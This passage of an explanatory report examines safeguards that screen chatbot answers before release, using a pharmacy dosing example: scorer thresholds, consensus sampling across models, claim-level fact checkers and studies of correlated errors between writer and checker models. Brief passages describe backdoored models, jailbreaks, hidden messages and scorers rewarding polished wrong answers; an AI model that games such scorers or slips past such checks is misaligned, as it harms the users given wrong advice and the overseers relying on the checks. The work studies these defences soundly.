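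| | Best of 32, threshold of zero | Two batches of 16, rising thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers passed | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Acceptable answers rejected | 74 | 548 |
| Unacceptable answers passed | 210 | 63 |
| Unacceptable answers rejected | 177 | 336 |

Rho and Lee emphasise the 70% drop in false acceptances, but the method also rejected an additional 474 acceptable answers, about three for every false acceptance it prevented. The counts in each column add up to 2,000, although the paper reports 1,000 test prompts. A positive tone is also easier to recognise than a wrong dose, so I expect a pharmacy's scorer to need an even stricter threshold, which would reject even more good answers.

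### Marking down unfamiliar drafts

Another repair targets the unusual drafts on which scorers make their worst errors. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small second network to predict the numbers that the scorer computes internally when it reads a draft. The network practises only on ordinary drafts, so its predictions are good for familiar text and poor for strange text. The size of its error therefore serves as a measure of unfamiliarity, and the chatbot subtracts it from the score:

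cautious score = score − λ × prediction error

The chatbot releases the draft with the highest cautious score, and λ sets how much unfamiliarity counts.

The researchers had a model with 3 billion weights write up to 512 drafts for each question in three test sets. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, MATH-500 of harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard of varied reasoning tasks. The second network practised only on GSM8K. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of drafts, then the accuracy at 512:

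| Choosing by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the scorer worked best. That result is stronger evidence of how badly the scorer did there than of how well the penalty works.

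Some of the improvement from the penalty may come from favoring the usual format, which happens to go with correct answers in these tests. For a problem about laundry, the scorer ranked a long, step-by-step solution first of 1,000 drafts, though its answer was wrong and it was not in the required format. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th. For another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct solution in the right format from 976th to first.

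Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety, but they tested it only on reasoning. The pharmacy would have reason to hesitate, because a draft that says "ten tablets" in the chatbot's usual style looks familiar, while a good reply to a rare emergency may not.

### Choosing at random, with better odds for higher scores

A chatbot can also pick a draft at random, with better odds for higher-scoring drafts. In the version that Aouad and colleagues tested, which is related to what other researchers call soft best-of-n, a draft's chance of release is proportional to exp(β × score). With β = 0, every draft has the same chance. As β grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n, which always releases the top-scoring draft.

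Suppose 99% of the pharmacy's drafts are correct and score 2, and the other 1% give the wrong dose but score 3. Best-of-n with 64 drafts releases a wrong dose 47% of the time. With random choice and β = 1, each wrong draft is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as each correct one, so the chatbot releases a wrong dose less than 3% of the time, however many drafts it writes. But if the wrong drafts score 7 instead of 3, the risk approaches 60% as the number of drafts grows. Random choice can also release drafts that the scorer rightly rates low, so it is a poor final safeguard against obvious harm.

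In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the peak result grew with the amount of training data in the same way for random choice as for best-of-n, so random choice still needs a well-trained scorer.

Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate random rule. It accepts or rejects drafts in a way that limits how far the released answers can move from the model's usual ones, and they prove that generating more drafts beyond a certain point doesn't make its results worse. On GSM8K, its accuracy held steady while best-of-n's fell. Yu and colleagues object that the rule is too cautious, because it holds back all unusual drafts, including better ones, and rarely beats best-of-n with a well-chosen number of drafts. A company may not need the rule if it can measure the right number, but otherwise the rule helps protect against the harm from generating too many drafts.

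### Releasing only what several models might have written

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, do without a scorer. Their method uses several language models and releases a draft only if enough of them could plausibly have written it. The company has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the program

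1. picks one of the models at random and has it write a draft,
2. asks every model how probable that exact draft is, and
3. releases the draft with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest answers divided by the average of all k.

If it has released nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose there are three models and s = 2. If all three give a draft the same probability, the program always releases it. If one model gives it a probability of 2.98% and the other two give it 0.01%, the average of the lowest two is 0.01% and the average of all three is 1%, so the program releases it only one time in 100. A single bad model can therefore propose harmful drafts, but the program will rarely release them.

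Kalai and colleagues prove that if the program runs for up to R rounds, the risk of a harmful answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If the two safest models each have a risk of one in 100,000, the risk over ten rounds is at most one in 10,000. The proof doesn't require anyone to define or recognise harm, so it also covers dangers that no inspection can reveal, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. But if the safest models give harmful answers 1% of the time, the limit for ten rounds is 10%, which is too high for a pharmacy.

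The drawback is that the program sometimes abstains. The probability that it does so after R rounds is (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z measures how much the models overlap. Z is the sum, over all possible answers, of the average of the s lowest probabilities. With ten rounds and Z = 0.3, the program abstains about 3% of the time. With Z = 0.01, it abstains 90% of the time. Long answers are a serious problem because two safe models rarely give similar probabilities to the same 200 words. The method looks more practical for short answers, such as the maximum number of tablets.

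The guarantee also depends on enough of the models being safe for the request. Kalai and colleagues consider the method better suited to backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in one model, than to jailbreaks, because the same jailbreak often works on many models. The guarantee applies to each request separately, so a user who keeps asking has more chances of getting an unsafe answer. The company must also be able to find the probability that every model assigns to any given text, which rules out models it rents through an interface that returns only text.

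*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that abstains less often. It stores the rejected drafts, and if no draft has passed by the last round, it flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or release one of the stored drafts that came closest to passing. This halves the abstentions for the same number of rounds, but Kalai and colleagues' limit on the risk doesn't cover the extra answers, because the original rule rejected them.

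## How does one model check another model's claims before release?

In a claim check, a model splits the chosen answer into separate statements and tests each one against evidence. This can catch a wrong dose, such as "ten tablets", in an answer that ranked first because it was polite and detailed. The scorer can miss that error because it gives the whole draft a single number.

### One answer from start to finish

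Suppose the scorer has picked this answer to the paracetamol question:

> Take one or two tablets at a time. Wait at least four hours before the next dose. Don't take more than ten tablets in 24 hours. You can take them with ibuprofen. If you take too many, get medical help at once, even if you feel well.

The program first decides whether the answer needs checking. It would check an answer that includes a dose but skip one like "You're welcome!" A model then splits the answer into claims. In this example, each sentence is one claim, but a sentence like "Take one or two tablets every four hours, up to ten a day" would contain three. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so the fourth claim becomes "You can take paracetamol tablets with ibuprofen."

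Next, the program looks for passages in the pharmacy's leaflet that bear on each claim, and a checking model compares the two:

| Claim | What the leaflet has on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One or two tablets at a time | The same dose | Supported |
| At least four hours between doses | The same interval | Supported |
| No more than ten tablets in 24 hours | A maximum of eight | Contradicted |
| Safe to take with ibuprofen | Nothing | Unsupported |
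| Get help after taking too many | The same advice | Supported |

The ibuprofen claim is true for most adults, but it isn't in the leaflet. "Unsupported" therefore covers true claims as well as invented ones. A contradiction is more serious, because either the answer or the leaflet must be wrong.

The program now has to turn five verdicts into one decision. If it released every answer in which most claims were supported, this one would go out with the wrong dose. It could instead withhold the answer, or ask the writer to change "ten" to "eight" and remove the ibuprofen sentence. *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* describes a production system that combines several detectors in a decision tree and rewrites the faulty text. A rewrite can introduce new mistakes, so the pharmacy should check the new version too, and withhold it if it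 fails.

### What each source of evidence can establish

Checking a claim against the leaflet can show that the leaflet supports it, but not that it is true. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses "faithfulness" for agreement with a supplied source and "factuality" for agreement with real-world facts. An answer that repeats outdated information from the leaflet is faithful but not factual.

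A web or database search can check more claims. FActScore, discussed by Oukelmoun and colleagues, splits a text into single facts and calculates the share that an outside source such as Wikipedia supports. A search could confirm the ibuprofen claim, but it could also find a page about stronger tablets or one that copies somebody else's error. A failed search is only weak evidence that a claim is false, since Gemini's double-check button has coloured true passages orange. The pharmacy could limit its search to a national medicines database, which would give it more reliable evidence on fewer subjects.

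The program can also ask the model that wrote the answer the same question again and see whether the answer changes. This check needs no source. A model that has made something up will often make up something else the next time, but the check will miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Measuring agreement with semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect confabulations, their term for arbitrary and possibly wrong answers that depend on things like the random seed.

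The program asks a question several times, and a model puts two answers in the same group if each follows from the other. "Eight tablets" and "The daily limit is eight" belong together even though they share only one word. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, give the formula:

semantic entropy = −(the sum of P × log P over all groups)

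P is the probability that an answer falls into the group. If the writer's interface doesn't return probabilities, the program can estimate P by counting what share of the answers fall into the group.

Suppose the pharmacy asks ten times for the daily maximum. If eight answers give eight tablets, one gives six and one gives ten, the entropy is 0.64. If four give eight, three give six and three give ten, it is 1.09. If all ten agree, it is zero, even if the dose they give is wrong.

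A single entropy value also can't show which part of a long answer is doubtful. The program has to turn each claim into its own question and ask the writer each question ten times, so the five claims in the paracetamol answer would need 50 more answers.

Li and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four fairly small open models, with 20 answers to each question. They set the threshold so that the method wrongly flagged 10% of the questions that a model answered reliably. It caught 76–87% of the questions that a model answered unreliably on TriviaQA's trivia questions, but only 51–57% on CoQA, where the questions form a conversation about a text. They counted a question as unreliable if more than two of the 20 answers shared too little wording with a reference answer, so some correct answers in unusual words probably counted as errors.

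### HaluGate: screen first, then mark the suspect words

HaluGate is part of vLLM Semantic Router, open-source software that chooses which of several models should answer each request. The vLLM project first described HaluGate in a blog post (vLLM, 2025), and *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains the design in more detail. HaluGate consists of three small classifiers, so it doesn't need a large language model to judge the answer.

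The first stage, the Sentinel, uses only the request to determine whether the answer will need a fact-check. For example, "When was Einstein born?" needs one, unlike "Write a poem about autumn." vLLM trained the Sentinel on 50,000 examples and reports 96.4% accuracy. According to Liu and colleagues, 40–60% of requests skip the remaining stages.

The Sentinel can skip an answer that is full of facts because it does not receive the answer. A customer who asks for "a friendly note to remind my mum about her paracetamol" wants a piece of writing, but the note will contain a dose. A pharmacy would be safer checking every answer that mentions a medicine.

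The second classifier, the Detector, reads the evidence, the question and the answer together. The evidence can be a document from the user or the result of a database lookup. For each token of the answer, the Detector estimates the probability that the evidence doesn't support it, then joins neighbouring tokens above a threshold (0.8 by default) into one passage. In vLLM's example, a database gives the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 metres, but the model answers with 1950 and 500 metres. The Detector marks only those two incorrect figures.

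The Explainer then uses natural language inference (NLI) to decide whether each marked passage follows from the evidence, contradicts it, or does neither. A contradiction gets a severity of 4 and an unsupported passage a severity of 2. If the passage follows from the evidence, HaluGate drops the flag. vLLM first tried to train one model to both find and classify the errors, but that model's F1 score was only 21.7%.

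The company chooses what happens to a flagged answer. HaluGate can block it, put a warning at the top, record the problem in the response's technical header for other software to act on, or only log it. When a factual question comes with no evidence to check against, HaluGate can mark the answer as unverified.

The published results fall well short of supporting vLLM's promise that HaluGate will catch such errors before users do. The Detector alone has an F1 of 59%. vLLM reports that it misses nearly half of the hallucinations and that a third of its flags are wrong. The Explainer can remove wrong flags, but it can't recover errors that the Detector missed, because it only reads marked passages. If these figures hold in use, HaluGate catches little more than half of the errors. Nobody has published its accuracy with all three stages running, and Liu and colleagues list tests on standard benchmarks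 as still in preparation.

Speed is its main advantage. A full check typically adds 76 milliseconds, compared with two to five seconds when GPT-4 acts as the judge, though the Detector alone needs about 365 milliseconds for 16,000 tokens of evidence. Liu and colleagues write the average cost of a request as

cost = S + p × (D + k × E)

S, D and E are the delays of the Sentinel, the Detector and the Explainer, p is the share of requests that need a check, and k is the average number of marked passages per answer. With vLLM's typical delays of 12, 45 and 18 milliseconds, one marked passage per answer and p = 0.5, the average delay is 43.5 milliseconds. Checking every answer without the Sentinel would take 63 milliseconds. Screening halves the work of the later stages but reduces the total delay by about 31%. The saving would be larger if the Sentinel ran at the same time as other checks that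 the company needs anyway.

### HallDetect: compare each claim with passages of several sizes

Oukelmoun and colleagues designed HallDetect to run on one consumer graphics card. HallDetect first prompts a language model with 7 to 9 billion weights to list the answer's claims, copying each one exactly even if it looks wrong. If the model "corrected" ten tablets to eight, it would hide the error from the checker. The model lists at most ten claims, so HallDetect can't fully check a very long answer.

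The program then cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives up to 31 overlapping passages. A long passage helps when the support for a claim is spread over several sentences. A short one helps when a single sentence contradicts the claim and the rest of the document would hide it. An NLI model with 435 million weights compares every claim with every passage, and the claim's score is

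score = highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

The two probabilities can come from different passages. In the researchers' example, the source is a news report about a city council, and a model has summarised it in three claims. The probabilities are illustrative:

| Claim | Highest support | Highest contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved $4.2 million for light rail | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
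| The mayor opposed the plan | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will have underground parking | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

In the report, the mayor praises the plan, and nobody mentions parking.

If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole answer. Otherwise it calculates the geometric mean of the scores (for five claims, the fifth root of their product) and flags the answer if the mean is 0.5 or lower. The rule is stricter than Oukelmoun and colleagues' description of it, which is that one confident contradiction can flag the answer. The parking claim would be enough by itself, with a contradiction probability of just 0.21. The true claim about ibuprofen might well trigger a flag in the same way, since each claim is checked against up to 31 passages and any of them could look like a contradiction.

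An answer can still pass when one of its claims scores just above zero. If four claims score 0.9 and the fifth scores 0.05, the geometric mean is 0.505 and the answer passes.

The researchers tested HallDetect on four sets of texts and with three different models to list the claims. These are the results with whichever model did best on each set:

| Test set | Texts | Precision | Flawed answers caught | F1 |
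|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN/DM | News summaries | 64.3% | 96.1% | 0.771 |
| FalseSum | Summaries with deliberate errors | 59.3% | 95.2% | 0.731 |
| PubMedQA | Biomedical answers | 51.2% | 97.7% | 0.672 |
| TofuEval | Summaries of dialogues | 22.4% | 94.4% | 0.362 |

HallDetect misses very few errors because it flags many summaries. If half of the news summaries contained an error, the figures in the first row would mean that HallDetect also flagged about 53% of the faithful ones. On that set, a checker that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67, so HallDetect's 0.771 is a modest improvement.

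Splitting the text seems to help find errors. When the same NLI model compared each news summary with the whole article in one step, it caught only 51.7% of the flawed summaries, though with higher precision (83.3%). However, HallDetect splits both the summary and the article, and the researchers didn't test the two changes separately. HallDetect also had a higher F1 on the news summaries (0.73–0.77) than the same small language models did when they reasoned step by step about the whole text (0.32–0.59).

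The biomedical results are the most relevant to a pharmacy, and they are mixed. With one of the three models, HallDetect's F1 was 0.455, while a simple measure of similarity between the answer and the source scored 0.603. The researchers claim no advantage on this set. They also haven't compared HallDetect with MiniCheck, a small trained fact-checker that they consider its closest competitor. HallDetect's main technical problem is pronouns. If the claim list contains "it is safe" without naming the medicine, HallDetect can report a contradiction that isn't there.

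### Twenty true claims and one false alarm

Even a fairly accurate checker causes trouble when one flagged claim is enough to withhold an answer. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent. As with bad drafts slipping past a threshold, the errors add up, and the chance of a false alarm on an entirely true answer with n claims is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 23% for five claims, 40% for ten and 64% for 20. Long, careful answers suffer most.

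The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of claims. With 20 claims and a limit of 5% for the whole answer, the checker may wrongly flag each true claim at most 0.25% of the time. This requires a much stricter threshold for flagging, so the checker will miss more false claims.

Multiple-testing methods make such corrections more flexible. They start by converting each score into a p-value, which is roughly the share of acceptable cases that look at least as suspicious. Li and colleagues estimate it from a calibration set of cases known to be acceptable:

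p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + size of the calibration set)

They then sort the p-values from smallest to largest and flag the case if, for any position j in the list, the p-value there is at most

α × j / (m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m))

Here α is the permitted rate of false alarms and m is the number of p-values. The sum in brackets protects against scores that tend to be wrong together. The full rule also has a small safety margin because the calibration set is finite.

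Li and colleagues use the rule to combine several scores for one question, such as semantic entropy and the overlap in wording between repeated answers. The same arithmetic can combine the claims in one answer. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, of which one is false, and the checker's scores for true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width whose averages are 2.5 standard deviations apart:

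| Rule | A lone suspicious claim needs a p-value of at most | Entirely true answers flagged | False claim caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5% | 64% | 80% |
| Divide by 20 | 0.25% | 4.9% | 38% |
| Li and colleagues' rule, α = 5% | 0.07% | 1.4% | 24% |

Both corrections prevent most false alarms, but they miss the false claim more often than they catch it. The sorted rule misses fewer false claims when several claims look suspicious. For example, it also flags an answer if ten of its 20 claims have p-values of 0.7% or less. But it does worst when there is a single wrong dose among 19 correct statements, which is the case a pharmacy cares about most.

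The size of the calibration set also limits the method. With 1,000 acceptable cases, no p-value can be lower than 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so a lone false claim could never reach the 0.07% in the table. To get a p-value that low, the pharmacy would need about 1,440 claims it knows to be true.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, combining the scores helped mostly by protecting against a bad choice of score. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the combination caught 82–91% of unreliable questions on TriviaQA and 57–71% on CoQA. Overlap in wording was the best single score for two of the four models on CoQA, but it caught only 30–57% on TriviaQA. The combination was never far behind the best single score, though on CoQA some single score always did slightly better. The researchers adjusted the rule's limits by experiment to get the 10% rate, so these results don't test the theoretical guarantee.

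A company can also avoid much of the problem by removing only the flagged sentences or by checking fewer claims. If the chatbot removes only flagged sentences, an entirely true answer with 20 claims loses one sentence on average, and the customer can still read the rest. If the pharmacy checks only the claims about doses, and an answer has two of them, the chance of a false alarm falls from 64% to about 10% without a stricter threshold.

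### Checking an answer against formal rules

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use logic instead of comparing two texts. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) shows how a company would set them up for a mortgage advice chatbot. The company uploads a document with its rules, and a language model translates it into a policy with three parts. Variables represent relevant facts, such as the customer's credit score. Types list the allowed values for variables that aren't numbers or yes-or-no answers, such as "insured" and "conventional" for the kind of mortgage. Rules connect the variables, for example by setting a minimum credit score.

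The pharmacy's policy could have one variable for the customer's age and another for the maximum number of 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, with this rule:

if age ≥ 16, then maximum = 8

When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into the same variables. A solver, a program that works out whether logical statements can all be true together, then compares the translation with the rules. AWS uses three main verdicts. An answer is valid if it is correct under the rules, invalid if it conflicts with them, and satisfiable if it could be true or false depending on facts that nobody has given:

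| Customer's age | Maximum in the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | Valid |
| 30 | 10 | Invalid |
| Not given | 8 | Satisfiable |
| Not given | 10 | Satisfiable |

The policy has no rule for children, so if no age is given, neither answer conflicts with it. The right dose therefore gets the same verdict as the wrong one. The pharmacy could add a lower maximum for children, which would make "ten" invalid at any age. It could also refuse to release satisfiable answers. AWS describes a system for power companies that rewrites an answer if the verdict is invalid or satisfiable.

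AWS advertises that its Automated Reasoning checks have an accuracy of "up to 99%", a best-case figure. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) defines this as accuracy "at detecting correct responses", and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. The service's research paper, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), makes the more precise claim that soundness is above 99% and the false-positive rate is near zero in identifying valid statements. A false positive here is a statement that the service wrongly confirms, equivalent to a miss in the other controls.

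High soundness therefore means the pharmacy can usually trust a "valid" verdict, but it doesn't show how many correct answers get one. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), which tests a similar kind of checker, measures this separately as completeness. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers follow from the policy, and the checker confirms 400 of those 900 and none of the other 100. It makes no false confirmations, but a pharmacy that releases only confirmed answers would withhold 500 correct ones.

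Most of the risk is in the translation, since the solver's steps are exact. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that language models usually produce logic with correct grammar but often get the meaning wrong. On one benchmark for translating tasks into a planning language, GPT-4o got the meaning right 24.8% of the time and the best specially trained model 34.2%, though those tasks differ from a pharmacy's rules. Bayless and colleagues reduce the risk by translating each answer several times and checking that the versions are logically equivalent. But this check again tests agreement, so a mistranslation that the model makes every time can still pass.

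The policy can also be wrong. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) says that the results depend on how well a company defines its policy, and announces tools for improving it. A company can test its policy with sample questions and the verdicts it expects, but these tests can only find gaps in the cases someone thought to include.

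## How often is the checking model right, and does it share the writer's errors?

Researchers measure how often a checker is right by counting its misses and false alarms on claims that people have labelled true or false.

The labels depend on which sources the labellers could consult. The claim about ibuprofen, for example, is missing from the pharmacy's leaflet but true for most adults. So when a checker disagrees with a label, the checker may be right.

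### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues, who introduced FActScore in 2023, had people check each claim in model-written biographies against Wikipedia. The checkers judged 58% of ChatGPT's claims to be supported. The researchers also built an automatic version, in which a language model judges each claim using Wikipedia passages. Its estimate of the supported share differed from the human figure by less than two percentage points.

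This tests the checker's total, not its individual verdicts. If 60 of 100 facts are true, a checker that rejects ten true ones and accepts ten false ones still reports 60%, although a fifth of its verdicts are wrong. Researchers comparing two models can tolerate such errors, but the pharmacy needs the right verdict on one dose.

Google DeepMind's SAFE (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) runs several Google searches for each fact and has a language model decide whether the results support it. On about 16,000 facts from the FActScore biographies, SAFE agreed with the human labels 72% of the time. The researchers checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76. If the other disagreements were similar, the human labels were wrong on at least 21% of the facts, and SAFE was right on at most 93%. The human labels were wrong partly because the labellers worked from Wikipedia, so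 they counted true facts that it didn't mention as unsupported.

### Asking several different models

Asking the writer the same question again doesn't reveal a mistake it makes every time. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes FINCH-ZK, a method that tries to catch such mistakes by asking other models too. It comes from Amazon Web Services and needs no documents to check against.

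FINCH-ZK rewords the question in several ways and sends each version to a model picked at random from a group. It then splits the original answer into sentences, and a judge model compares each sentence with each new answer. A new answer counts as 0 if it supports the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it does neither. The sentence's score is the average, with more weight on the more reliable answers.

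Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has written "Don't take more than ten tablets in 24 hours", and FINCH-ZK collects ten new answers with equal weights. If seven contradict the sentence, two support it and one doesn't mention a maximum, the score is (7 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.75. A sentence with a score close enough to 1 counts as contradicted, and one such sentence marks the whole answer as false. Another model can then correct the flagged sentences and revise the answer.

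The researchers tested FINCH-ZK on FELM, a set of 847 answers in which people had labelled the false sentences. The counts below follow from the percentages they published. The GPT-4 results come from FELM's creators and date from 2023:

| Checker | Flawed answers caught, of 282 | Sound answers flagged, of 565 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, from memory | 111 | 67 |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 130 | 71 |
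| GPT-4, with reference documents | 144 | 80 |
| SelfCheckGPT, an older method that compares repeated answers | 151 | 54 |
| FINCH-ZK, all new answers from Claude 4 Sonnet | 146 | 43 |
| FINCH-ZK, new answers from several models | 150 | 29 |

All six missed nearly half or more of the flawed answers. Using several models instead of one cut false alarms by a third but caught only four more flawed answers. The number caught varied between 150 and 163 depending on the number of new answers, so a difference of four could easily be chance. If different models made unrelated mistakes, using several should have caught many more flawed answers.

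The choice of judge mattered more. With Claude 4 Sonnet judging all of an answer's sentences at once, FINCH-ZK caught 86.7% of the false sentences, compared with 53.1% in the standard version. But only 41.5% of the sentences it flagged were false, and based on the published figures, it also flagged about a quarter of the true sentences.

### Why shared mistakes matter

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 claims the pharmacy's chatbot writes are false. If the checker misses 10% of false claims regardless of which model wrote them, 10 reach customers, or 1% of all claims. If the checker shares many of the writer's errors and misses 60% of its false claims, 60 reach customers, or 6% of all claims.

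The same checker might miss 10% of the errors in a published test, where other models wrote the answers, and 60% of the errors that the pharmacy's own chatbot makes. The pharmacy therefore needs to test the checker on that chatbot's mistakes.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, used wrong answers to sort models into families and found that the models' errors were systematically related. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same errors, using published answers to multiple-choice questions. One set covers 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In another set, with 349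 models and usually ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

More accurate models shared more errors. In the first set, the researchers' regression gives about 60% for two models of average accuracy and about 74% for two models each one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. In the second set, sharing a company added about seven points and sharing a basic design about eight, which was more than the effect of accuracy.

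Buying the checker from a different company doesn't guarantee a different model either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in the first set, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Some of these shared mistakes may be correct answers that were marked wrong, because the questions come from MMLU, a widely used test known to contain some wrong answer keys. If two models both give the right answer to a question with a wrong key, they count as making the same error. This would affect the most accurate models most, because they have the fewest real errors, so it could explain part of the rise from 60% to 74%. It is unlikely to explain why nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance.

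The 60% also isn't the share of the writer's errors that a checker would accept. A checker that compares a claim with what it remembers accepts an error only if it is wrong on the same question and wrong in the same way:

share of errors accepted = chance that the checker is wrong too × chance that it has the same wrong answer

If the writer gets 10% of its claims wrong, this gives:

| | Checker wrong too | Same wrong answer | Errors accepted | False claims released, per 1,000 |
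|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 10% | 33% | 3.3% | 3 |
| Partly shared mistakes | 50% | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| Checker wrong whenever the writer is | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60 |

So the example of 60 false claims is close to a worst case for models that agree 60% of the time when both are wrong. The middle row may be more typical, though its 50% is only an assumption. Even in that row, the checker misses nine times as many false claims as it would if its mistakes were unrelated to the writer's.

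### Why a vote among fifteen models can lose to one

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested taking the most common answer from 15 models. This majority vote got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it looked attractive.

The result would have been very different if each of the 15 models had been right 75% of the time, independently of the others. The majority would then have been right about 98% of the time. Voting removes an error only when fewer than half of the models make it.

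At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the researchers take to mean that the models collectively "know" the answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the questions had four options each, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer about 98.7% of the time. The researchers also conclude, more usefully, that a company should look for a better model or better documents before adding more votes.

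The Colombian results also suggest that a checker is more likely to catch invented details than popular misconceptions or rules that have recently changed. Invented details, such as a made-up page number, tend to differ from one model to the next, but both models may have been trained on the same outdated pages. For the pharmacy, an old maximum dose that is still common online is therefore more dangerous than a dose its chatbot made up.

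### Judges that favour similar models

A judge model that grades answers from memory will give too much credit to models that share its mistakes. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were wrong. Similarly, a checker that has wrongly learned that a dose is "ten tablets" will pass that dose and flag the correct one.

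Earlier studies had found that models prefer their own answers, so many public rankings don't let a judge rate itself. This rule wouldn't stop a judge from favouring other models that resemble it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges do this when reading free-text answers.

To measure resemblance, the researchers need to correct for accuracy, since two models that are usually right will usually agree. Their measure is

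similarity = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 81.3% of the questions, nearly always because both were right. If they actually agree on 95%, their similarity is (0.95 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.73. A score of 0 would mean they agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 would mean they always agree. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give each option.

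In one study, nine language models graded 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge rated it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is legitimate, because a good judge should resemble accurate models and rate them highly. After the researchers corrected for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

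A judge can be lenient. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 41% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. When Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions in its own words, its larger relative Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers correct. If the smaller model was right equally often both times, the judge accepted at least half of its wrong answers. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, did better on the multiple-choice version (51%), but the same judge rated only 67% of its written answers correct.

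The larger judges were generally less biased in this way, which is a reason to use a strong model as the checker. But Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. A stronger checker will know more, but the errors it makes are more likely to be ones a strong writer also makes.

### Is a second model worth having?

A second model can be useful without being completely independent of the writer. Axios' *One AI isn't enough anymore* (2026) reports that AI companies increasingly pair models in the hope of catching errors that one model might miss. In the middle row of the table above, the checker still stops 70 of the 100 false claims. The writer might stop fewer if it checked its own work from memory, since it would often repeat its original errors. A second model can also catch a citation that doesn't support its sentence or a total that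 doesn't add up, which depends more on careful reading than on different knowledge.

The case against relying on a checking model is that two models trained on much the same text will share many false beliefs, and the second model's approval can make an error look confirmed. Good writing may add to the problem, since a polite, detailed answer with the wrong dose could mislead a checker as easily as it misled the scorer.

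FINCH-ZK's own results contain a hint of this. The researchers used it to correct Llama 4 Maverick's answers to 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. According to a program that read the chosen options automatically, the number of right answers rose from 135 to 152. A judge model that could compare the full answers with the official explanations rated 85 accurate before the correction and 180 after it. At least 28 of those 180 were therefore not counted as right by the program. The published figures don't show whether the judge passed wrong answers because the revised text read well or the program failed to recognise some right ones.

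Harvard's commentary on AI-written research reports makes a similar point about human readers: non-specialists find errors hardest to see in polished, well-structured text, which is what AI writes best.

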